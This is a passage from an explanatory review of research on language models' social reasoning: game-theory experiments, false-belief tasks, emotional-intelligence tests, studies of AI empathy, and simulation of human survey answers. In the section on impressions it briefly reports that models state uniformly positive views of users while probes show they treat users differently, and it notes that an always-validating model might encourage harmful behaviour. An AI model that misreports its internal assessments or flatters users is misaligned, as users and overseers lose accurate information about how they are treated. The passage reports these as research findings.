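The Llama base model predicted nearly every move its opponent made, yet played almost as badly as someone choosing at random. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this mismatch the "knowing-doing gap". Spreading moves evenly is sensible against a skilled, unfamiliar opponent, because it leaves no pattern to exploit, but not against one that has played rock sixty times in a row.

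The gap may not be a failure to understand others. In a further experiment, Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, exactly what its opponent would play next. Its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the counting program, which had to learn everything from experience. The model had nothing left to infer about its opponent, so its remaining errors must have come from something else. Riemer and colleagues attribute them to difficulty in reasoning over a long record of past rounds.

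The small reasoning model played about as well as the counting program, even though it got more than a third of its predictions wrong. It may have simply repeated whichever moves had won. When its opponent instead reacted to its moves, as in tit-for-tat, its regret rose to 0.91.

Literal theory of mind is enough for some purposes, such as when Tom asks a model what Maya meant and then decides for himself what to do. If he lets the model answer his messages, it also needs to act on what it has worked out.

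### Thinking about what the other player thinks

Unlike an opponent that always plays rock, people have thoughts to consider, and they know that others are trying to predict them. Researchers describe this with levels of reasoning. Suppose Tom and Maya are playing rock-paper-scissors, and both have mostly played rock lately.

At level zero, Tom doesn't think about Maya and plays rock out of habit. At level one, Maya expects rock and plays paper. At level two, Tom expects Maya to notice his habit and play paper, so he plays scissors. Maya could go one level further, expect scissors, and play rock.

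The best level of reasoning is exactly one above the opponent's, so more levels aren't always better. If Tom reasons at level two while Maya is only following her own habit, his scissors lose to her rock. Researchers can't tell from a single move how someone reasoned, since rock is the choice at both level zero and level three. They need many rounds to tell the levels apart.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used two games to do this, with 2,099 runs of language models and 251 people. In the first, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026), in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, used the same game and give the employee's points:

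| | Employer inspects | Employer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Employee works | 50 | 0 |
| Employee shirks | 0 | 50 |

The employer scores in the two cases where the employee gets nothing, so each player gains by outguessing the other. Every person and model played 150 rounds as the employee. The employer was always an algorithm that tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how its own past choices would shape the employee's expectations. Its settings came from the average play of people in an earlier study.

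Sohail and colleagues prompted three of the models in two ways, either asking for a choice straight away or first asking the model to predict what the employer would do. They gave GPT-5 only the direct prompt because the model already reasons before answering.

| Player | Mean points per round, ordinary prompt | Mean points per round, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | not tested |
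| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 and the GPT-4.1 that predicted first did about as well as people, with no statistically significant difference. But an employee who decides whether to work by tossing a coin each round will average 25 points whatever the employer does. People averaged only about two points more than that, and three of the models, given the ordinary prompt, averaged far less. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%. Both kept shirking even though an employer that keeps track will soon inspect an employee who nearly always shirks.

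Predicting first helped every model, though not always because the predictions were good. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, but it now worked in about 40% of rounds, which made it harder to exploit and raised its score to the average for a coin flip. Gemini's predictions were worse than chance. An employee who always plays the best reply to its prediction earns 50 points when the prediction is right and nothing when it is wrong, so Gemini's 22.4 points correspond to being right about 45% of the time, which in a game like this means the algorithm was outguessing it. Still, Gemini earned eight points more per round than it did without predicting.

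### Learning from rewards and learning about the opponent

Scores alone can't show whether a player thought about the employer. Sohail and colleagues therefore wrote down several rules that a player might be following and checked which one best predicted each group's choices. The simplest learning rule, reward learning, ignores the employer. It keeps a value V for each action and changes the value for working after a round of work:

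V ← V + η(R − V)

R is the reward the employee just received, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the value changes.

The next rule, fictitious play, tracks the employer instead. It keeps an estimate P of the probability that the employer won't inspect:

P ← P + η(o − P)

Here o is 1 if the employer didn't inspect this time and 0 if it did. Working is worth 50 − 100P points more than shirking, so the employee should work whenever P is below one half.

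The most sophisticated rule, influence play, adds what the employer is likely to conclude from the employee's own behaviour:

P ← P + η(o − P) + κ(w − Q)

The new term contains w, which is 1 if the employee worked and 0 otherwise, and Q, the employee's guess at how likely the employer thought the employee was to work. The number κ sets the term's weight. If the employee works when the employer didn't expect it, the employer will probably trust the employee more and be less likely to inspect next time.

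Suppose that P is 0.5, Q is 0.2, and both η and κ are 0.3. The employee works, the employer inspects, and the employee earns 50 points. A reward learner will tend to work again because working has just earned points. Under fictitious play, P falls to 0.35, which also favours work. Under influence play, the extra term adds 0.24 to that, so P rises to 0.59 and the employee should shirk, because an employer who has just seen the employee work is less likely to inspect next time.

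Influence play best fitted the choices of both people and GPT-5. With the ordinary prompt, reward learning best fitted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, and no learning rule fitted Gemini better than a fixed probability of working. When the models predicted first, influence play best fitted GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and fictitious play best fitted DeepSeek. Sohail and colleagues take these shifts as evidence of more sophisticated reasoning.

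The best-fitting rule in a small set may still describe a player poorly, so the study also had each fitted rule play the game. The rule fitted to people closely matched their play. It worked in 35% of rounds, compared with 34% for the real players, and switched between working and shirking about as often as they did. The reward-learning rule fitted to DeepSeek worked in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek worked in 1.4%. GPT-5's rule was a partial match, working about as often as GPT-5 did but switching in 43% of rounds, compared with GPT-5's 53%.

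Gemini's results show why these labels shouldn't be read too literally. The rule with beliefs about beliefs fitted Gemini's choices best, yet Gemini predicted the employer less accurately than random guessing would have. The fit shows that Gemini's choices depended on past rounds roughly as that rule's would, not that Gemini computed anything like P or Q.

### Opponents at three levels

In the second game, Sohail and colleagues had people, GPT-5 and DeepSeek play rock-paper-scissors against algorithms that reasoned at level zero, one or two, for 40 rounds each. They renamed the moves J, Q and Z for the models because models tend to favour some of the usual names whatever the situation.

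GPT-5 outscored people at every level of opponent sophistication, and its advantage was large. Its score rose by about 0.06 points per round with each level, while people's scores fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. When DeepSeek was asked to predict first, its decline halved, but its overall score didn't rise.

Another fitted rule estimates, round by round, which level a player thinks the opponent is using. According to this rule, GPT-5 usually reasoned one level above its opponent, which is ideal, against opponents at levels zero, one and two. People did this clearly against level zero, only partly against level one, and not against level two.

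This is impressive, but the contest wasn't quite fair, because people had three seconds to choose and had to remember what had happened, while the models had no time limit and a written list of the last ten rounds. If choosing the right level won games, players who did it more often should also have scored clearly higher, but the correlations were weak and none was statistically reliable. The analysis also left out the 45% of rounds in which the rule found no clear belief about the opponent's level.

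GPT-5 could have won without attributing any belief to its opponent. A level-one opponent tends to play whatever beats the other player's recent favourite, and a player might spot this pattern in a list of J's, Q's and Z's and exploit it. That would still be a real skill, and more than most of the models in these studies managed. People who play this game well may not think much about beliefs either.

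### Giving someone a false belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* reverses the usual story test. The researchers specify what a character should end up believing, and the model must produce that belief by moving people and objects, without telling the character anything.

For example, the goal may be for Olivia to end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is at reception. The model can send Olivia to the break room with the laptop, send her on to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to reception. If it moves the laptop while she is still in the room, she will know that it has been moved. Harder goals concern what one character believes that another believes, or combine up to three such aims that must all be met at the end.

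The researchers set 120 goals in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. They gave these to six models and shared them out among 40 people, who dragged characters and objects around a screen. For the models, they also turned each task into an ordinary story with questions. These are the pass rates for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| Player | Answering questions | Acting |
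|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | not tested | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

The four models did about equally well on the story questions, with Gemini slightly ahead. On the tasks that required them to act, GPT-5 finished far ahead of the rest and Gemini came last. The other two, both older and smaller Claude models, passed almost none of these tasks. So a story test can be a very poor guide to how well a model can act on its knowledge of what people believe.

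Acting wasn't always harder, though. GPT-5 failed the questions for 102 of the tasks but succeeded at 74 of these when it had to act. The researchers can't fully explain this, but suggest that training models to work as agents may have made them better at tasks in that form. It may also help that a model making its own plan can pick one whose effects are easy to follow, while a model answering questions has to follow whatever story it is given.

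The human score should be interpreted with care. Participants first had to pass two practice tasks, which should have raised the average, but they had only one attempt at each real task and no special reason to excel. The researchers built the screen version because people did unexpectedly badly in an earlier trial of a text-only version. People were more consistent than GPT-5 across settings. The same plan works equally well in a hospital and at a wedding, so GPT-5's unevenness suggests that it relied partly on the wording.

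The characters are also much easier to manage than real people. They go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they have seen, whereas a real person in Olivia's place might wonder why she had been taken into the break room, shown a laptop and taken out again. Because the characters have no desires, this task, like the one with Sally and Anne, tests the reading of beliefs much more than of motives.

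### Playing to win and knowing what to want

Algorithms make good opponents for an experiment because every player faces the same one. But the algorithm playing the employer in the inspection game never gets bored, resents being cheated, or starts to care more about being liked than about winning. With people, a model would have to notice such changes, and a rule that worked for the first fifty rounds might fail in the next fifty. Playing well is also different from playing as people do, so researchers compare models with people in the money-request game, where players ask for a sum and earn a bonus for asking for slightly less than their opponent.

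In all these studies, the researchers also gave the models a goal, by specifying either which outcomes earned points or what Olivia should believe. Tom's hardest problem may be that he wants both his weekend and Maya's good opinion, and nobody has told him how much each is worth. If the argument from missing motives is right, a model would probably struggle with that choice, but these games can't test whether it would.

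They do count against a stronger version of the argument, which says that nobody can outthink other people without social motives. Hsieh and colleagues provide some human evidence on this point from 33 people who played the inspection game and had damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that other studies have linked to the motivation to help others. These patients took longer to choose than healthy people but earned as much, and influence play described their choices equally well. They still had plenty of motives, including the cash bonus, and other parts of the brain may have compensated for the damage. But the result fits the idea that working out an opponent's next move depends little on caring about the opponent.

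## Recognising feelings and responding to them

The games had clear rules and scores, and no player had to notice that anyone was upset. But when Tom reads Maya's message, he may work out that she is hurt, feel some of the hurt himself, and want to put things right. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, treat these as three parts of empathy. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what someone feels. Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, while still knowing whose feeling it is. Motivational empathy is concern for the person and a readiness to help. They expect AI to do well at cognitive empathy but think current AI lacks the other two.

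People can also have one part of empathy without the others, as when a swindler recognises a widow's grief but doesn't care about it. Tests with scored answers measure only cognitive empathy. Researchers also ask people how a model's reply made them feel, but the answers are evidence about those people and only indirectly about the model.

### Emotional-intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. In one question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the model must choose whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The human scores come from the studies that first validated the tests.

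| What the test asks | Models | People | What decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would help someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% | Experts' judgement |
| What someone feels, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% | A theory of emotion |
| Which two emotions someone has | 85% | 67% | Typical signs of each emotion |
| How to think about one's own troubles at work | 86% | 56% | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping |
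| How to deal with an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% | A theory of conflict management |

Overall, the models averaged 81% and people 56%. Even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got 76%. The human figures may be a little low, since several of the original samples were mostly students. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave the tests to 467 adults, using short versions of two of them, the average was 62%.

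The right answer is less obvious in an emotion test than in a false-belief task, where Sally either saw the marble move or didn't. Test designers can count whichever answer most people or most experts choose as correct, but then someone more perceptive than the experts loses points for it. Designers can also rely on a theory. According to appraisal theory, emotions depend on how people judge what is happening to them. The end of something unpleasant produces relief, so Alfonso should feel relieved when his unpleasant supervisor leaves. A real Alfonso might feel regret if he had spent two years winning the supervisor over and was about to be promoted. The answer key describes what people typically feel, so a high score shows that a model agrees with psychologists about typical cases. Some of that agreement may come from psychology texts in the model's training data.

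Neither a habit learned in post-training of choosing whatever sounds kindest nor memorised answers would explain the scores well. In the test about upset colleagues, each of five strategies, including avoiding the person and competing with them, is right for exactly four of the twenty questions, so a model that always chose the same strategy would get 20%. The models could have memorised the answers to the three tests whose questions are all available online, but copyright protects the questions about coping with one's own troubles at work, and the models did best on those.

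The models also tended to do better on questions that more people got right (a correlation of 0.46). Schlegel and colleagues suggest that models and people may use the cues in the stories in similar ways. It is also possible that some questions are unclear or have a doubtful answer key, which would lower both groups' scores.

Schlegel and colleagues then asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests, including the right answers. Raters judged 88% of its situations not to be highly similar to any of the originals. The new tests were about as hard as the old ones on average, but some were much easier or harder than the originals. People got 93% on ChatGPT's version of the first test in the table, compared with 69% on the original, but only 47% on its version of the test about pairs of emotions, compared with 68% on the original. Since ChatGPT wrote the answer key, these scores measure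 how far people agreed with ChatGPT. People who did well on the psychologists' version of a test tended to do well on ChatGPT's too, so the two versions measure something similar.

Schlegel and colleagues claim only that the models' answers are consistent with cognitive empathy. They add that people often do worse in life than on a test because they are tired, busy, or would rather not know what someone thinks of them. Tom might score very well on a question about Maya and still not ask himself that question on a Friday evening when he wants to pack.

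### Impressions of people

Before working out what someone feels, people usually form an impression of that person. *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* (Tak, 2025) compares several models' impressions of people in nearly 26,000 invented events, such as a professor praising a student or a stranger confronting a nurse, with the predictions of affect control theory, a sociological theory that scores how good, powerful and active people seem. According to the theory, an impression depends on who acts, what they do, and to whom, so a nurse who mocks a frightened patient should seem much worse than one who mocks a bully.

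Most of the models relied mainly on who was acting. A model that relied only on this would rate both nurses, and a third who comforted the patient, equally favourably. The researchers tested models with and without post-training and found that post-training changed the impressions in ways that were hard to predict. Some models' impressions became more extreme, others moved further from the theory, and the changes seldom made the models more sensitive to context.

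This is somewhat at odds with the high scores on emotional-intelligence tests. Each question on those tests carefully describes one person, and the story usually contains everything needed to answer. Tak's events combine only a role, an act and a recipient, so a model has less information and is more likely to rely on the role. The comparison was also with a theory's predictions, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the theory. Still, someone who judged Maya mainly as "a girlfriend" and paid little attention to what she wrote would be bad at understanding people.

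Models also form impressions of their users, but asking models about them doesn't work well. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) found that models tend to report very positive impressions of whoever wrote the prompt, so it used probes, simple programs trained to estimate a model's impression from its internal activity. These estimates helped predict how good the model's answer would be and how much it would hedge, so a model may treat users differently even if it reports a positive impression of all of them.

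### Who makes people feel heard

In the first comparisons, people outside the conversation judged the replies. In a 2023 study, clinicians compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to 195 medical questions from an internet forum, without knowing who had written them. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic and 4.6% of the doctors', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. In seven of the eight empathy studies that review covers, the models did at least as well as doctors. Doctors answering strangers on a forum aren't at their most empathetic, but raters in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also found AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders.

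An outsider can't say whether a reply comforted its recipient, so Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had people describe a difficult situation of their own and then sent them a reply. Either a person or an AI system wrote the reply, and the researchers separately varied whether they told the recipient it came from a person or from AI. AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but replies of either kind made people feel less heard when they thought AI had written them. When the labels were truthful, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt about equally heard by both.

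*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond differently to a reply when they believe a person wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held across short and long replies, quick and delayed ones, and several models. Some participants suspected, without prompting, that the supposed human had used AI, and they rated the replies lower. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (BFHU, 2025) reports that people given a choice said they would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot immediately.

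Label effects of this kind can be quite small. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, whose first study had 1,050 participants, participants rated advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic when it had a human label than when it had an AI label. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who saw the human label would give a higher rating than someone who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

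### Two trials from 2026

In everyday life, people usually know whether they are writing to a chatbot and choose whether to do so. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had participants repeatedly choose a human or an AI reply, always truthfully labelled. In three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to see their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives. Participants then rated the replies on a seven-point scale.

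| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human reply | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and other people picked for good replies | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings in the first study measure overall quality, and those in the others measure how heard people felt. People mildly preferred a human reply but rated the AI replies higher. In the first and last studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. The AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, so its size depends a good deal on which humans the AI is compared with. Letting people choose may also have favoured the AI, because they rated AI replies only for situations in which they had wanted one,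 and AI replies may work well in those situations.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which 492 students spent about fifteen minutes exchanging answers to set questions with a human or AI partner. Some got small talk and others got deeper questions, about their most treasured memory or what they valued in a friend. When participants believed their partner was human, the deeper questions left them feeling closer to an AI than to a real person, by about a third of a standard deviation. With small talk there was no clear difference. Believing that the partner was an AI lowered closeness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though people still felt closer at the end than at the start. They also wrote shorter answers when they believed they were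 writing to an AI.

The AI's answers contained more words about itself, its emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. But the treasured memories belonged to students whom Google's PaLM 2 had invented. The partners' answers, human and AI, were also all written before the trial began, so participants felt close to partners who had read nothing they wrote. Closeness is therefore poor evidence that a model has understood anyone, however much it matters to the person who feels it. The deeper conversations also used only six human and six AI partners, too few to support strong conclusions about people or models in general.

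A reply to a real message has to fit what the person wrote, so the studies by Yin and colleagues and the last one by Wenger and colleagues do provide some evidence about cognitive empathy. But accurate reading is still hard to separate from good wording, because a reply like "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that you're upset" fits most descriptions of a bad week. Short emotional passages also seldom leave room for a serious misreading, and *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) points out that the claims of AI superiority come from replies to such passages.

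### What the label takes away

The psychologist Anat Perry, who also worked on the studies of Rubin and colleagues, thinks that people are right to value an AI's sympathy less. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) quotes two reasons from her 2023 article. One is that people want someone to share their pain or joy, and they lose any sense of that when they know AI produced the words. The other is that human empathy is demanding and limited, whereas AI's "entails no emotional or time cost". When a friend stays on the phone until two in the morning, you learn that you matter more to her than sleep. You can't learn this from a model's reply, because it would have answered anyone, at any hour, in the same way.

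Perry has since developed the second reason in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), which proposes that genuine empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, such as how close it is and whether the other person will be there in future. A reply that took little effort to produce is weaker evidence about these things. Carlos Montemayor and colleagues make a related argument about medicine. According to *Why care resists coding*, they consider empathy a limit in principle on what AI can do there. One of those colleagues, Jodi Halpern, argued in 2001 that an emotionally neutral listener can make people feel insignificant, and *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) applies this worry to AI carers.

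*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, examines how AI's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, leaving aside whether AI can have empathy. People get tired of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers, and favour their own group. In the researchers' informal tests, ChatGPT did none of these. A lonely person who feels understood at three in the morning benefits, whatever produced the words. The researchers also warn that people might lose patience with friends whose sympathy runs out, and that a model that validates everyone might encourage someone who is treating his partner badly. They think hiding that the words came from AI would be dishonest, and concede that people may feel most cared for when someone has made an effort for them.

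The two sides could both be right, because they address different questions. Perry explains what a recipient learns from a person's empathy, while Inzlicht and colleagues measure how much the recipient benefits. Neither needs to claim that models feel anything. They disagree mainly about how much of the benefit remains once people know that a model wrote the reply. The experiments suggest that much of it does, at least for a single reply.

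If Perry is right that the label matters because people want shared feeling and concern, it should matter little for replies that only show understanding. A report of one of her talks, The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), describes roughly this pattern. Participants valued replies that expressed understanding about equally whether they were labelled human or AI, but preferred the ones labelled human when the replies expressed shared feeling, and especially when they expressed care. This is good evidence for her view, because a general dislike of AI should have made participants value all three kinds of AI reply less.

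The study of medical advice, however, suggests a broader distrust of AI. The AI label lowered ratings of reliability by about as much as ratings of empathy (0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations), although advice can be reliable without being heartfelt. Wenger and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants' preference for humans may be part of a wider aversion to algorithms. Probably both this distrust and Perry's account are partly right. In the medical advice study, participants rated advice labelled as coming from a doctor who had used AI as no more empathic than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. Perry's account can explain this, since readers can't tell how much of the effort was the doctor's, but so can distrust of any advice involving AI.

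Effort is a bigger problem for her account. Wenger and colleagues asked participants how much effort had gone into each reply, and the more effort people saw, the more heard they felt. But in all four studies, they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. Perhaps they took the question to mean how much effort a person would have needed to write such a reply, or perhaps they forgot that writing one takes a model almost no effort. Either way, they didn't spontaneously discount the AI's replies for being easy to produce.

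Tagesson and Stenseke object that the value of empathy can't depend only on what the recipient believes about it, since a parent's concern is worth something even to a child who doubts it. They also think attitudes will change once people have AI companions that care more for one particular user than for anyone else. That would imitate the selectiveness of human concern, but the owner would still learn little from the companion's devotion, because it would have been equally devoted to any other buyer. A change in attitudes also wouldn't show that the companion shares a feeling or wants to help. The ratings can't show this either, because they record what recipients think is behind the words. Health researchers often avoid the problem by defining empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, as *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes. A model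 can plausibly meet that definition because it doesn't require sharing the patient's feelings, and a doctor who feels nothing can meet it for the same reason.

If empathy is mainly a sign of what to expect from someone, the label should matter most between people who have a future together. Suppose Tom gets a model to write "It doesn't sound fine, can I call you?" and Maya finds out. The message was right about how she felt, but she had taken it to mean that Tom had noticed and would probably notice next time. Now she has to reconsider both. Wenger and colleagues had participants choose between a machine and a stranger they would never hear from again, and acknowledge that AI might compare differently with someone the recipient already knows.

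## Reproducing people's answers in surveys and experiments

If models can't reproduce behaviour that springs from drives, their answers should differ from people's when researchers give them a question that many people have already answered. Researchers call this method behavioural simulation. The task is less demanding than consoling Maya, but sounding warm doesn't help the model, because nobody rates its tone.

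Comparing a model's answers with people's is harder than it looks because people disagree. Suppose many people read about Tom and Maya and rate whether Tom should cancel his weekend plans, from 1 (certainly not) to 5 (certainly). A model answers the same question many times.

| Answer | People | Model | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 80% | 20% |
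| 4 | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 30% | 0% | 20% |

The average answer is 3 in every column, so a researcher who compared only averages would conclude that the model matched people perfectly. But the model's most common answer is one that only a tenth of people gave, and it never gives either of the two answers people gave most often. Total variation distance, a common measure, adds up the gaps between two columns and halves the sum. By this measure, the model is 70 percentage points away from people, while answers picked by rolling a five-sided die would be only 20 points away.

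Researchers can get a model's distribution of answers from the probability it gives each option, or by asking it what percentage of people would choose each one. With the second method, the model describes people rather than answering as they would. A pollster can know that 30% of voters hold an opinion without being inclined to voice it, so accurate percentages are closer to evidence that a model can read people than that it behaves like them.

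### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, put 20 existing datasets into one multiple-choice format. The participants came from more than 130 countries, and the questions cover political opinions, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality and even how funny jokes are. The score compares a model's distance from people with that of an even spread:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / even spread's distance)

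A perfect match scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. The model in the example would score 100 × (1 − 70/20), or −250, and would have to get within 12 points of people to score 40. (For the real scores, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, since the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than an even spread of answers would have. Larger models generally did better. For example, the assistant version of Qwen2.5 scored −12.04 with 3 billion parameters and 27.61 with 72 billion. Letting models reason for longer made almost no difference, perhaps because people don't deliberate much over such questions.

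The total doesn't show how widely scores varied between datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on one set of opinion-survey questions but only 5.5 on choices between gambles. It scored −19.2 on the jokes and −9.2 on a questionnaire about Machiavellian attitudes, such as being willing to manipulate others. Developers train assistants not to sound manipulative, and Hu and colleagues think this training caused the low questionnaire score. The score may therefore not support the argument from missing motives, which says that models lack people's reasons for manipulating each other.

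Those scores are for models from early 2025, and no SimBench scores for their successors seem to have come out. *OdysSim* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but on a different set of more than twenty tests, so its results can't be compared directly. On a narrower subject, *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that the GPT-5 models scored only slightly higher than the GPT-4.1 models (59.9 against 57.0). GPT-4.1 itself scored ten points lower than its smaller version, GPT-4.1-Mini. So newer and larger models don't always simulate people better, although size clearly helped on SimBench.

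Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with versions post-trained to follow instructions. On questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions post-training lowered scores. Pretraining teaches a model to spread probability over everything people might write, whereas post-training rewards it for giving a single answer that raters like. The comparison has a flaw, though, because Hu and colleagues read probabilities from the base models but asked the post-trained models for percentages.

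### Base models and assistants

Comparing a base model with the assistant that developers make from it is useful. If the critics are right about drives, neither model has any, so missing motives can't explain why one predicts people better than the other.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. A model reads the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, and researchers record the probability it assigns to the participant's next response. In one experiment, people press a key to say whether a string such as "bunkpunk" is an English word. In the paper's example, a participant wrongly rejects "seaplane". A model scores well on that response if it assigned the mistake a reasonable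 probability, so knowing English perfectly isn't enough.

Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training. Newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but the loss from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that base models pick up people's usual shortcuts and mistakes from text, and that reasoning training then replaces them with correct answers.

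The assistants' most probable answer matched the participant's less often than the base model's did, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain why assistants predict people less well. The effects are small, since psychologists usually call even a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small. Post-training makes models somewhat worse at predicting people, but it doesn't come close to erasing what they learned in pretraining.

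Telling a model about the participant hardly helped. When Binz and colleagues added facts such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis, the effect was never more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. A person would probably do little better with such facts, because knowing that Tom is 35 and went to university barely helps to predict whether he will cancel his weekend plans.

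Base models and assistants differ most in how well they predict people's decisions in games with several rounds. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used 120 pairs of models to predict 10,050 human decisions. For example, people had to decide whether to accept a share of a sum that lost value each round, or whether to believe a seller who profited from every sale. Base models predicted better in 213 comparisons and assistants in 22.

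The result reversed when the players had no history. Assistants won about four comparisons to one on games with a single round, and about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues think post-training teaches models how people ought to behave, which is a fair guide to simple choices. Once players have a history, they bluff, return favours and punish each other, and the base models predict this better.

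Bluffing and revenge are clear examples of motivated behaviour. A base model has no more reason to want revenge than an assistant does, yet it was better at predicting the behaviour of people who may have wanted it. At least part of the assistants' failure must therefore come from their training. The count of wins doesn't show how large each win was. Also, the people in these games were playing against language models, usually without knowing it, so they may have behaved a little differently from people who face each other.

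These results also help explain why the best assistants outscored the best base models on SimBench. SimBench has no rounds, and its questions don't include earlier answers from the same person, so a base model has no personal history to use.

### What more computing power might fix

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, asked which of the remaining gaps will close as developers train larger models. They tested 85 small base models that differed only in how much computing power had gone into training them. The models predicted answers to the World Values Survey, choices in psychology experiments, and Americans' answers to the next round of questions in a long-running study. Predictions on all three tasks improved steadily with more computing power.

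They then used 35 larger base models to estimate how far added computing power might improve these predictions. In one experiment where people learn which option pays best, the top model predicted 72% of choices correctly, and reaching 90% would take roughly 40 times as much computing power. The American study looks much harder, since going from 65% to 70% there would take over a thousand times as much computing power.

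Improvement also depends on whose opinions the model is predicting. Models with better scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning were clearly better at predicting Canadians' opinions, but hardly any better at predicting those of people in Pakistan or Myanmar, whose cities the training text mentions less often. Ziems and colleagues still estimate that about 83 times more computing power could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. This is hard to believe because the estimate comes from extending a straight line, and extending it a little further would give an impossible error below zero.

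About a third of the psychology experiments showed no clear prospect of improvement. They include gambles that measure how much people dislike risk, and tasks in which people find that one option pays well and guess that related options will too. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes by training them further on people's choices in the experiments. On four of the five tasks most resistant to improvement, the larger fine-tuned models were still no better than the smaller ones.

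Of these failures, the one on risk best fits the argument from missing motives, because people who turn down a good gamble are often afraid of losing. Models were also weak at predicting choices between gambles on SimBench. But Ziems and colleagues point out that the same person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next, which limits how well anyone can predict these choices. The other tasks that remained difficult in their study, such as the one about related options, have more to do with how people learn than with what they want.

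### Centaur

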